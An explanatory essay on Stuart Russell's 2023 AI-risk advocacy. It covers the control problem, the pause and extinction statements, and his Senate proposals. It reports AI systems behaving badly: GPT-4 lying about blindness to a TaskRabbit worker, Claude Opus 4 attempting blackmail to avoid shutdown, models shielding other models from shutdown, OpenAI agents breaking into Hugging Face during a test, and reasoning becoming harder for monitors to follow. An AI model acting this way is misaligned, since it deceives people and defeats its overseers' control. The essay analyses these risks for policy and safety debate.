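# Stuart Russell's public advocacy on AI risk in 2023

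## Who Stuart Russell is and why he thinks advanced AI could escape control

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He spent much of 2023 arguing in public that machines more capable than people could escape human control, and that governments should regulate the companies building them. He and Peter Norvig wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. More than 1,500 universities use it, according to *It's time to get rid of the CEO* (Bomke, 2026), an interview with Russell for the German newspaper Handelsblatt. He founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, and in 2019 he published *Human Compatible*, a book on the same subject for general readers.

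The first edition of the textbook, in 1994, ended with a chapter called "What if we succeed?", but Russell told Bomke that at the time he thought dangerous systems were very far off and expected researchers to find safeguards along the way. He changed his mind during a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014, when he saw that a route might emerge to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension. Since then he has worked on what he calls the control problem, which is how people can permanently keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

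OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Russell told the World Economic Forum that year that hundreds of millions of people had now had a taste of what real AI would be like, and that the world was paying attention as it never had before. His own expectations also changed. He told CNN in May 2023 that he had been "mostly skeptical" of large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, as a route to real intelligence. But a group of Microsoft researchers had spent weeks with GPT-4 and reported "sparks" of general intelligence, which he found "pretty shocking". In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), his written evidence from that July, he said that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt AGI was much closer than previously thought. By then he had signed the March open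 letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful models.

### The trouble with fixed objectives

Russell (2022) made the core of his case in *If We Succeed*, before ChatGPT was released. *If We Succeed* starts from the definition of intelligence that AI researchers adopted in the field's early years, which holds that a machine is more intelligent the better its choice of actions serves its goals. In what Russell calls the standard model, people supply the objective, such as checkmate or the address typed into a navigation app, and the machine finds the means. This works well in chess, where the designer can write down the whole goal, but Russell argues that there is very little chance anyone can do so in the real world.

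In the resulting failure, the machine achieves its objective, but the objective was wrong. He names this failure after King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for, even when he touched his food.

His usual real-world example is the recommender system, the software that chooses what a social media user sees next. Companies train it to maximise clicks or time on the platform. It can score well by showing people what they like, but also by gradually changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict, and Russell thinks this has happened. Users with extreme views are more predictable, so one would expect the training to push people towards extreme views, though no engineer intended it. The example illustrates the mechanism well, but the evidence that the mechanism is at work is weak. Russell relied on theoretical analysis, simulations and "common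 sense", and he acknowledged that outsiders could not run the large experiments needed to test the claim because the platforms would not cooperate.

Engineers can rewrite a recommender's objective when they dislike the results, but Russell worries about machines capable enough to anticipate the rewriting. A machine that is switched off or given a new goal will usually fail to achieve its current one, so a good planner with a fixed objective will treat human interference as an obstacle. It may act early, for instance by acquiring resources or deceiving people about its intentions. None of this requires consciousness or malice. Russell wrote that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and humans who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly.

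As a remedy, he proposes leaving the machine uncertain about its objective. In an assistance game, a mathematical model with at least one human and one machine, the machine's only aim is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it starts with a probability distribution over what they might be. It updates that distribution from what the human does, says and forbids.

The result that matters most for control concerns the off switch. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has, by its estimate, a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it proposes the action and leaves the switch within the owner's reach, and if the owner judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, and the average is 6. In general, with U standing for the action's value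 to the human,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

so the machine never loses by deferring. If it is already certain of U the two sides are equal and it gains nothing by deferring, which is the position of a machine built on the standard model. The proof depends on the quality of human judgement, however. If the owner in the example chose wrongly more than four times in ten, the machine would serve her better, on its own reckoning, by not asking. Russell lists human irrationality among the open problems, along with the questions of whose preferences count and what to do when preferences change.

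In 2023 Russell told CNN that this work had "moved ahead quite slowly". He said perhaps fewer than 100 people in the world were working on it, while tens of billions of dollars were going into the older approach. Researchers would also have to rebuild the theory and the algorithms before they had products to sell. A year later, in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) described a machine that worked out what a player of the video game Minecraft was trying to build and helped, but he said nobody was ready to tell people to replace ChatGPT with such a system.

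### Goals learned by imitation

Chatbots don't fit this picture well, because nobody gives an LLM a goal like checkmate. Developers adjust the billions of parameters of a network until it predicts the next word of human text well, then adjust them further according to people's ratings of its answers, a phase Russell likens to saying "good dog" and "bad dog". In 2022 he had argued that the danger came from objectives that people put into machines. For LLMs he needed a different argument, that they might have objectives nobody had put there, and this seemed worse to him.

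Russell argues that training teaches a model to imitate human writing, which is guided by the writers' goals. People choose their words to win an election, sell a product, or persuade someone to marry them. A model that imitates those choices well may do so by acquiring something like the goals. In the 2024 talk he based this inference on Occam's razor, since the simplest imitator of a goal-driven process is likely to resemble that process. He compares the goals to languages. A model that learns from mixed text develops separate modes for French and English, and it could likewise develop one for persuading and one for courting, with the conversation determining which becomes active. The goals need not be consistent, so the same model might argue to one user that global warming is a grave threat and to another that it is a hoax. People may want a model to help them find a spouse but not to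 seek one for itself, so a goal that is ordinary in a person can be "deviant" in a machine.

His main example was "Sydney", a chatbot that Microsoft built on an early version of GPT-4 and added to its Bing search engine. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, it produced page after page about being in love with him and why he should leave his wife. When Roose changed the subject to garden rakes, the chatbot gave him advice and then went back to love. It looked to Russell as if something in the conversation had activated a goal. He conceded to the World Economic Forum that "you could come up with other explanations", but he thought this was the natural one.

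The obvious alternative explanation is that the model was continuing a pattern. Once a transcript contains several declarations of love, the most likely next passage is another one, and fiction is full of obsessive lovers. Both explanations predict the return to romance after the rakes. But a model pursuing a goal should change tactics when the first one fails, while a model continuing a pattern should mostly repeat itself. The passages that Russell reproduced for the Senate are very repetitive. Microsoft's remedy was to cap conversations at five prompts and then wipe the model's memory of them. This does not settle the question either, because a mode that the conversation switches on would also disappear when the conversation was wiped.

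Russell's other example was a lie told by GPT-4. He told the World Economic Forum that GPT-4 "figured out" that it could pay a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep machines out, and that it claimed a visual impairment to hide that it was not human. But according to the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that ran the test, the testers' prompt assigned the task of hiring a human and supplied a TaskRabbit account. Gadget Review's *GPT-4 Lied About Being Blind to Trick a Human Worker* quotes further hints the testers gave during the task. The testers did not suggest the lie. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model's written reasoning was that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. GPT-4 therefore produced a deception that served a goal, which is more than Sydney's transcript shows,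 but the goal came from the testers. The episode supports Russell's older argument about what a capable system will do to achieve an objective it has been given, but it provides little evidence about goals picked up from human text.

Later experiments have produced much stronger behaviour but left the same ambiguity. When Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 was told it would be shut down and replaced by an AI with different goals, it attempted blackmail 96 per cent of the time, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The essayist chorrocks writes in *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive* that the model learned that an executive called Kyle would decommission it at five o'clock, and also that Kyle was having an affair. He doubts that the result reveals a real will to survive. The scenario supplies both a motive and a means for blackmail, which makes a threat the obvious way to continue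 the story. But a model with access to email would still send the threat, even if it were only continuing the story. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, because changing the prompt might remove a pattern but would not remove a settled goal.

Some of the newer work fits the imitation argument better. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California researchers who found models acting to protect other models from shutdown. One explanation was that the models reproduce a human pattern of protecting those with whom people empathise; another was a more general aversion to harming other agents. Other evidence suggests a different origin for machine goals. In July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an incident that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called "what misalignment looks like". METR, an independent evaluator, concluded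 that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Few human authors write with that aim, so it looks more like a product of training for high scores, which is closer to the King Midas example than to the Sydney one.

Russell has continued to make the imitation argument. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026), he told a summit in New Delhi in November 2026 that AI which learns from humans is picking up their survival instinct, and that this would give it a reason to act pre-emptively against people if it faced a general threat. He now has two explanations for why a model might resist shutdown, that any fixed objective can lead to it and that imitating humans can too, and seeing a model resist does not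 reveal which was the cause.

Russell said in 2023 that AI companies could publish every parameter of a model and still not understand how it worked. That remains largely true. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, told Axios that developers are "sort of growing" these systems, and Anthropic has a team whose stated goal is still to discover how they work. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer have since given researchers a partial view, but that view may be getting worse. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's own tests showed a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. OpenAI maintains that the reasoning is still legible, according to Last Week in AI.

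### The 14 quadrillion dollar magnet

If the danger is as Russell describes it, one might expect developers to stop. His explanation of why they do not is a sum. He told the Senate that general-purpose AI would be worth about 14 quadrillion dollars, a quadrillion being a thousand trillion, and *If We Succeed* contains the working. Suppose AGI raised everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, which Russell sets, somewhat arbitrarily, at the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, an extra $674 trillion annually. To value an endless yearly income as a single sum today, one divides it by the discount rate, the rate at which money loses value to us for each year we must wait for it. At 5 per cent:

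$674 trillion ÷ 0.05 ≈ $13,500 trillion, or $13.5 quadrillion.

The figure is uncertain. Russell calculates that it falls to $9.4 quadrillion if the technology takes ten years to phase in and to $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. Doubling the discount rate would halve it. The figure also measures the gain to all of humanity, which is far more than any company could collect, and is based on the assumption that the machines stay under control. But his point would hold even if the figure were much smaller. One per cent of the total is still $135 trillion, compared with the $20 billion he told the Senate that eight organisations pursuing AGI had raised in the first three months of 2023.

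Russell calls the prize a magnet because its pull grows as it gets closer. Each advance makes the payoff look nearer and more certain, which draws in more money and makes it harder to stop or change direction. The pressure to continue would then be greatest just as the machines were becoming hard to control, which is a large part of why he looks to governments to restrain development.

### How far off he thought it was

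In 2023, Russell did not believe that LLMs were AGI or that just making them larger would get there. He told CNN that they were one piece of a jigsaw puzzle whose shape nobody yet knew. He said that a sheet of paper with a clever paragraph on it also sounds intelligent, and that LLMs were somewhere between the paper and a person.

Russell told the Senate that LLMs had no memory beyond the text in front of them. He said they could not deliberate at length, because each output came after a fixed number of processing layers, and so they had difficulty with complex plans. They also still got multi-digit addition wrong after millions of examples. He thought more data and computing power were unlikely by themselves to lead to AGI, which would also need a design that necessarily yields a consistent internal model of the world, a truly cumulative way of learning and discovering, and a way to plan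 and manage activity over long periods. He declined to say when these breakthroughs would come. He reminded the senators that Lord Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

Several of these limits no longer apply. Models now produce long stretches of reasoning before they answer, and each new word involves another pass through the layers, so the fixed number of layers no longer limits how long they can deliberate. As agents, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as 98 per cent. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI assistance, and AI wrote proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in complexity theory open since the late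 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Of the three breakthroughs, long-range planning has clearly advanced a great deal. The proofs are real discoveries that build on earlier mathematics, but they do not show that a model applies what it learned on one problem to the next. It is hard to tell from performance alone whether the models contain a consistent world model.

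Later events have not clearly tested his claim about scaling, because developers did more than scale up the methods of 2023. OpenAI credits Astra to a combination of pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment work. If reinforcement learning on long reasoning counts as a new idea, Russell was right that scaling alone was not enough. If it counts as more computing power spent on much the same networks, he underestimated how far those networks would go. In his favour, he told the Senate in 2023 that Google planned to combine pre-training with reinforcement learning. Another of his forecasts has fared worse. In 2022 he thought it likely that within a decade the field would return from end-to-end deep learning to modular systems built on logic and probability, but the leading companies have so far moved in the opposite direction.

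In the Handelsblatt interview of January 2026, Russell described the newer reasoning models as language models combined with classical algorithms that search through many possible steps of thought. He said this brought them nearer to AGI, but probably not all the way, and that further ideas were needed. His gut feeling was that there was a 25 per cent chance these ideas would arrive before investors lost patience, and a 75 per cent chance the bubble would burst first. He regarded the 25 per cent case as in some ways worse, because the companies would then have machines more powerful than people and no solution to the control problem. He gave those odds before GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's mathematical results. By September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was saying he personally believed the company had reached AGI, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*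 (2026) reported, although Russell's standard of matching people in every relevant dimension is demanding.

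## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the case he made in the press

In March 2023 Russell signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from new technology. The letter asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said that outsiders should be able to verify the pause, that it should cover every important developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly.

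The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols would have to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI work could continue. The signatories also asked policymakers for measures including regulatory agencies for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm.

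The pause letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", as Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring power by the amount of computation in a training run, but gave no figure.

Sources disagree about the letter's date. The institute's page gives 22 March, and *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) counts the first anniversary from that day. Russell gave 29 March in an article for the Observer. On 29 March, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (Daily Nous, 2023) reproduced the key passages, and Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures. The institute had been gathering names under an embargo, which broke when someone shared the letter on social media. The letter is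 therefore dated 22 March, but the public first saw it about a week later. By August 2026 the page showed 31,810 signatures. A count of more than 50,000 from May 2023 may include names the institute had not verified.

### Why Russell signed

Russell explained his position in *AI has much to offer humanity*, published in the Observer on 2 April. He hoped the letter would start a serious discussion of safeguards. He also described asking Sébastien Bubeck, first author of the Microsoft paper on "sparks" of general intelligence, whether GPT-4 had developed goals of its own and was acting on them. Bubeck replied, "We have no idea."

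A few weeks later he told the World Economic Forum that the technology was moving fast while governments moved slowly, and that a pause would let regulation catch up. He thought the chance might not last, and cited Paul Berg, an organiser of the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, after which biologists agreed limits on genetic engineering. Berg wrote in 2008 that once commercial interests begin to dominate the conversation, it is too late to regulate.

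Russell told CNN in May that he "wasn't involved in writing" the letter. The institute says its staff wrote it "in consultation with" experts such as Russell and the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Both accounts can be true if he advised and others drafted, but then he was closer to the text than his remark suggests. He doubted that companies would restrain themselves. When the World Economic Forum's interviewer asked about voluntary codes of conduct, he gave the example of chatbots that offer medical advice and said a code would be no good because "there's money to be made".

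Russell's account of the letter does not quite match its text. In the Observer, he described its central demand as being that nobody should release a powerful system until its developer has shown that it is safe, but the letter's central sentence is about training. A rule on release would let a lab build a dangerous system and keep it in-house, and on Russell's own theory of control, that system might escape. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

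In another way, Russell's version is much stricter than the letter. The letter's pause would end after six months regardless of what anyone had learned, while his condition lasts until a developer meets it. He also told CNN there was "no way to show that large language models and their descendants are safe". Taken literally, the two statements together would keep every new LLM off the market indefinitely, but he did not present them that way. He told CNN that the goal was to enforce design constraints that keep AI controllable, not to stop it from becoming more intelligent than people, much as regulators let aeroplanes fly as fast as they like provided they are safe.

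Many other signatories also wanted something different from what they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories about their reasons for signing. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none had signed with much hope of a real six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenarios in parts of the letter. One signatory, the Rice University computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter.

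The signatories interviewed had signed to slow development, give cautious companies cover, push regulators to act or get the public's attention. They talked at length about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power, and none of them thought the free market could be trusted with AI. Only about a quarter of those approached took part, and the researchers admit to "unabashed sampling bias", so the proportions may not hold for the other signatories. But the interviews do show that signing the letter did not necessarily mean accepting Russell's theory of how machines escape control.

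### What the critics said and what he answered

The institute's letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of language models, in its first footnote. The title refers to the idea that an LLM repeats what it has read, with some randomness and no understanding. On 31 March the paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, rejected the letter. They argued, in a passage reproduced by Axbom (2023), that its language inflated what the systems could do and deceived people into seeing "a sentient being behind the synthetic media". They said this encouraged users to trust ChatGPT too much and shifted responsibility from the people who built the software to the software itself. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they called the harms "real and present" and said regulators should concentrate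 on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They did support some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

When Russell discussed the risks of AI on CNN, he began with present ones: recommender systems, software that discriminates when it filters job applications, and automated blackmail. He told the World Economic Forum about a case in which ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment incident, named a real person as the culprit and cited newspaper articles that did not exist. He wanted penalties to fall on the company that deploys a system.

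Russell disagreed with the four critics about how capable the models were. He told CNN that an LLM is "more than just a parrot". In Business Today's *AI guru Prof Stuart Russell explains why he signed a letter*, he gave the example of a mathematical proof written as a Shakespearean sonnet, which a system that only mixed and matched old conversations would struggle to produce. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 support his view and make it hard to maintain that "human-competitive intelligence", one of the phrases the critics objected to, is imaginary.

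Russell did not answer, in either interview, the claim that warnings about future catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. The institute replied that the two concerns are "not mutually exclusive", which is true but does not show that legislators with limited time will attend to both. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews with signatories are modest evidence against the critics, since even people who had signed an alarming letter were mostly preoccupied with current problems. But those signatories were specialists, and the critics were worried about the public and its representatives.

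Other researchers thought a pause would do harm. On 7 April Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, argued against it in an online discussion. According to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*, LeCun compared the letter to "a new wave of obscurantism". He favoured regulating products that reach the public, but saw no point in regulating research, which produces the knowledge needed to make the technology safer. In the transcript *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, he adds that people clever enough to build a superintelligent system would very likely be able to give it good objectives. Ng made a more practical case in his newsletter piece *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*. He argued that a pause would not work unless governments enforced it, and that a government-enforced pause would damage competition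 and innovation. He also thought six months would achieve little in a journey of decades towards AGI.

LeCun had just accused Russell and others of being prophets of doom, and Russell replied to him by name, telling the World Economic Forum, "We're not predicting doom. We're saying we need to work on containment." That reply did not address the point about objectives, but his King Midas argument already does, because skill at building machines does not help people write down what they want. He told CNN it was "really hard to figure that out", especially for eight billion people who want different things.

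Russell answered the concern about innovation by citing Chernobyl. He said that the number of new nuclear plants commissioned each year fell by a factor of about ten after the accident, and argued that an industry that avoids regulation may be destroyed by its first disaster. This supports safety rules but does little to support a pause. He had no reply on whether six months would make any difference, and the institute accepted that its reforms would "undoubtedly take longer". It hoped the proposal would help create the political will for them.

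LeCun and Russell were closer on policy than the argument over doom suggests. Russell's rule against releasing a system without proof of safety would regulate products, and LeCun said he was "all for" regulating products. They would still have disagreed about how much proof to demand. LeCun opposed the demand in the letter's text, which was to stop the training.

### No pause

No lab announced the pause. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to one. When a podcast host asked why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to stop, Pichai asked what that would mean if other companies carried on, and said there was no effective way to do it without governments. Russell did not mention Pichai in the CNN or World Economic Forum interviews. He would have had little to dispute, since the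 letter already named a government moratorium as the fallback.

Russell was more hopeful about OpenAI. He told the World Economic Forum that whether a pause had taken place was "up for debate", that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put out a statement "essentially agreeing with the open letter", and that the company would not be training GPT-5. This was too generous, because Russell had mistaken Altman's endorsement of regulation for an agreement to stop. Speaking at MIT on 13 April, Altman agreed with parts of the letter but said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023). He also said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, but he was describing the company's work that month, and it has since gone as far as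 GPT-6 Astra.

Russell gave two answers to those who said that the United States could not slow down because China would not. The first concerned draft Chinese rules, published after the letter, that required AI systems to output true information. Russell pointed out that LLMs cannot guarantee this, and said that many people therefore saw the rules as a de facto ban. But Chinese companies went on to release LLMs to the public, so there was no ban in practice. His second answer, that another country's recklessness is no reason to copy it, does not depend on the Chinese rules. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

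### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russell and his co-author Norvig signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern deep learning. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories on the first day. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter in March. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

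The May statement was much easier for a chief executive to sign than the March letter. The head of a leading lab who signed the letter would have had to stop the company's main project or explain why not. Signing the statement meant committing only to an opinion about priorities, and a lab can "mitigate" a risk while training ever larger models. Altman had criticized the letter for lacking nuance, but Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement hardly had more. The call for a pause had probably put him off more than the lack of nuance.

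The organisers kept the extinction statement short because they thought people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted everyone to know how many experts shared that concern. To get those experts' signatures, they left out any probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would happen. Someone who feared a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could therefore sign alongside Russell, who feared a machine with the wrong objective. The statement is good evidence that leading scientists and the heads of three major labs took the risk of extinction from AI seriously in 2023, but not that they agreed with Russell about the cause or the remedy.

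Critics repeated the complaint about distraction. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that other AI risks are just as important and much more urgent, because a "rogue human" using AI is more likely than a rogue machine to do the same damage, and could do it far sooner. Bender and Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. The extinction statement did not describe a mechanism he could examine.

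Russell had already agreed with his critics that misuse would come first. Asked that spring whether he worried more about bad actors or about a system going rogue, he said he was "not too concerned at the moment" about GPT-4 going rogue, while misuse was "certainly very feasible". He imagined someone using it to write a million tailored pieces of disinformation before lunch. He still wanted to act early on the risk of a system going rogue because "once you lose control, you don't get it back", which makes it a bad idea to wait for the first failure before writing the rules. The critics' best answer is that rules for a machine nobody has yet built may be the wrong ones. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now that agents have broken out of a test.

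### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

Russell also signed the Statement on Superintelligence when the Future of Life Institute released it on 22 October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names him among the signatories and defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want to prohibit its development until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute's page showed 134,015 signatures by August 2026, about four times as many as for the pause letter.

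| | Pause letter, 2023 | Extinction statement, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Risk of extinction from AI | Development of superintelligence |
| Demand | Immediate pause, by government order if necessary | Global priority | Prohibition |
| Duration | At least six months | None given | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |

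The 2025 demand would not restrict ordinary model training, but it has no end date. Russell again described it more mildly than its text suggests. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he said, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell's description fits the condition about scientific consensus, which a developer could in principle meet by solving the control problem, but not the condition about public support, because people could refuse a superintelligence that every expert considered safe.

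Altman and Amodei did not sign this time, according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), an interview with Russell. In it, he gave the kind of numbers that the extinction statement lacked. He argued that if society accepts a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The article gives Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 25 per cent and Pichai's as 10. Russell concluded that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. His multiplier is loose, since 10 per cent is ten million times one in 100 million, though spreading the risk over many years would reduce that ratio. The executives' figures are also guesses, but even if they were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be far above his limit.

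Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the value of showing that a consensus exists. Someone would have to decide which training runs count as steps towards superintelligence, and the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" had raised the same problem two years earlier.

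## His evidence to the US Senate and what became of his proposals

On 25 July 2023, two months after the extinction statement, Russell gave evidence to the US Senate's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists five senators as present: Richard Blumenthal (the chair), Josh Hawley (the senior Republican), Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Marsha Blackburn. The other witnesses were Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who, like Russell, had signed the extinction statement.

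Four days earlier, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal called these "unspecific and unenforceable" and said he wanted the hearing to lead to "real laws, enforceable laws". He said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush with very few law enforcers. Russell did not ask for a pause, and neither his speech nor his written testimony mentions the letter he had signed in March. When Blackburn asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, he said no.

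### The developer's burden of proof

All of Russell's proposals rested on the principle that AI companies should have to show that their systems meet set safety criteria before selling them. If a company could not show that its system was safe, he said, "so be it". In his written testimony, he pointed out that makers of aircraft, medicines, nuclear plants and sandwiches already have to meet such a requirement. Food safety experts had assured him that sandwiches are subject to far more regulations than AI systems.

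He gave the senators an example of how demanding such a standard can become. Nuclear regulators, as he remembered it, first asked designers to show that a reactor would have a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years, then once in a million years, and now once in 10 million. These figures are for a single reactor. With 400 reactors running, which is roughly the number in the world, the average time between accidents would be

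10,000 ÷ 400 = 25 years under the first standard, and

10,000,000 ÷ 400 = 25,000 years under the latest.

However, the 10 million figure is a designer's calculation. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and cores have melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, so the actual record is closer to the first standard.

Engineers can make the calculation because they know how often pumps and valves fail and how one failure leads to another. Nobody can do the same for an LLM, and Russell told the senators that AI was in the "infant stages" of a comparable understanding.

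### What he proposed

Russell wanted people to have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. He suggested that machine-made images might carry a big red frame. Text is harder to label, so he recommended a proposal from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, that companies store every output of their models in encrypted form. A social media platform could then check a passage against these records without seeing anyone's private conversations.

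He also asked for a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, especially those that control nuclear weapons. The simplest version in his written testimony would bar computers from controlling any physical device designed to inflict physical harm. Taken literally, this would outlaw guided missiles. He acknowledged that military weapons fell outside the subcommittee's jurisdiction, and gave the civilian example of a door camera with a weapon to deter intruders.

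Russell proposed that the law require providers to give every system a demonstrably effective kill switch that could terminate it and all its copies. Providers would have to use it if the system copied itself or broke into other computers. Russell's theory predicts that a capable machine with a fixed objective will try to prevent its own shutdown, so a kill switch is most useful for systems that cannot yet outwit their operators.

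Self-copying and computer break-ins were also among his red lines, as were defaming real people and helping terrorists build biological weapons. A system that crossed a red line would be subject to compulsory recall from the market, and could return only once the company had shown that it would never do the same thing again.

Russell supported a licensing system and a new federal agency to enforce all this. Providers would need licences and would register their hardware, software and possibly their largest training runs. He did not think this had to be burdensome, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits and some 50,000 new restaurants open every year. An agency could also write rules faster than Congress can. The European Union had needed to add a new section to its draft AI Act because the drafters had not been thinking about LLMs when they began.

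His last proposal was aimed at people who would ignore these rules. Computers today run any program not identified as malicious, and Russell wants them to run only programs shown to be safe. At first, the hardware would check for a cryptographic signature from an authorised producer. Later, each program would come with a mathematical proof of its safety, a technique called proof-carrying code. The producer would have to find the proof, which is hard, but the hardware could check it quickly. Criminals could not easily avoid these checks by making their own chips, because a chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars.

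Russell admitted that the change would be "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users. It is also unclear what the proof would have to establish. Programmers can prove that a program never accesses memory it has no right to use. But an LLM is a fairly simple program that multiplies huge tables of numbers, and its dangerous abilities are in the numbers, so a proof about the program would not show what the model might do. The signature check avoids this problem, but it requires someone to decide which producers to authorise, and Russell had hoped to avoid that kind of licensing.

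### How recall would pay for safety research

Russell told the senators that no government agency could match the money going into AI. He put it at roughly $10 billion a month, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic science. His written testimony credits the investor Ian Hogarth with a lower figure of $20 billion a quarter, or about $6.7 billion a month. The comparison holds up with either figure, because the foundation's budget for the year was about $9.9 billion, or $0.8 billion a month. The written figure is about eight times that monthly amount, and the spoken one about twelve times.

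Since governments could not outspend the companies, he wanted to change what the companies spent their own money on. A recalled system earns nothing until its maker can show that the fault will not recur, and the company might go bankrupt in the meantime. His written testimony had also mentioned possible fines, and he proposed an amount at the CogX technology festival in London in September 2023. A developer whose system crossed a red line would lose 10 per cent of its annual revenue as well as its product, which he said "puts the existential risk on the company" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*).

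Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from one model and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model will cross a red line. A six-month recall would cost it $5 billion in sales and the fine another $1 billion, so its expected loss is 20 per cent of $6 billion, or $1.2 billion. Any research that removed the danger for less than that would pay for itself.

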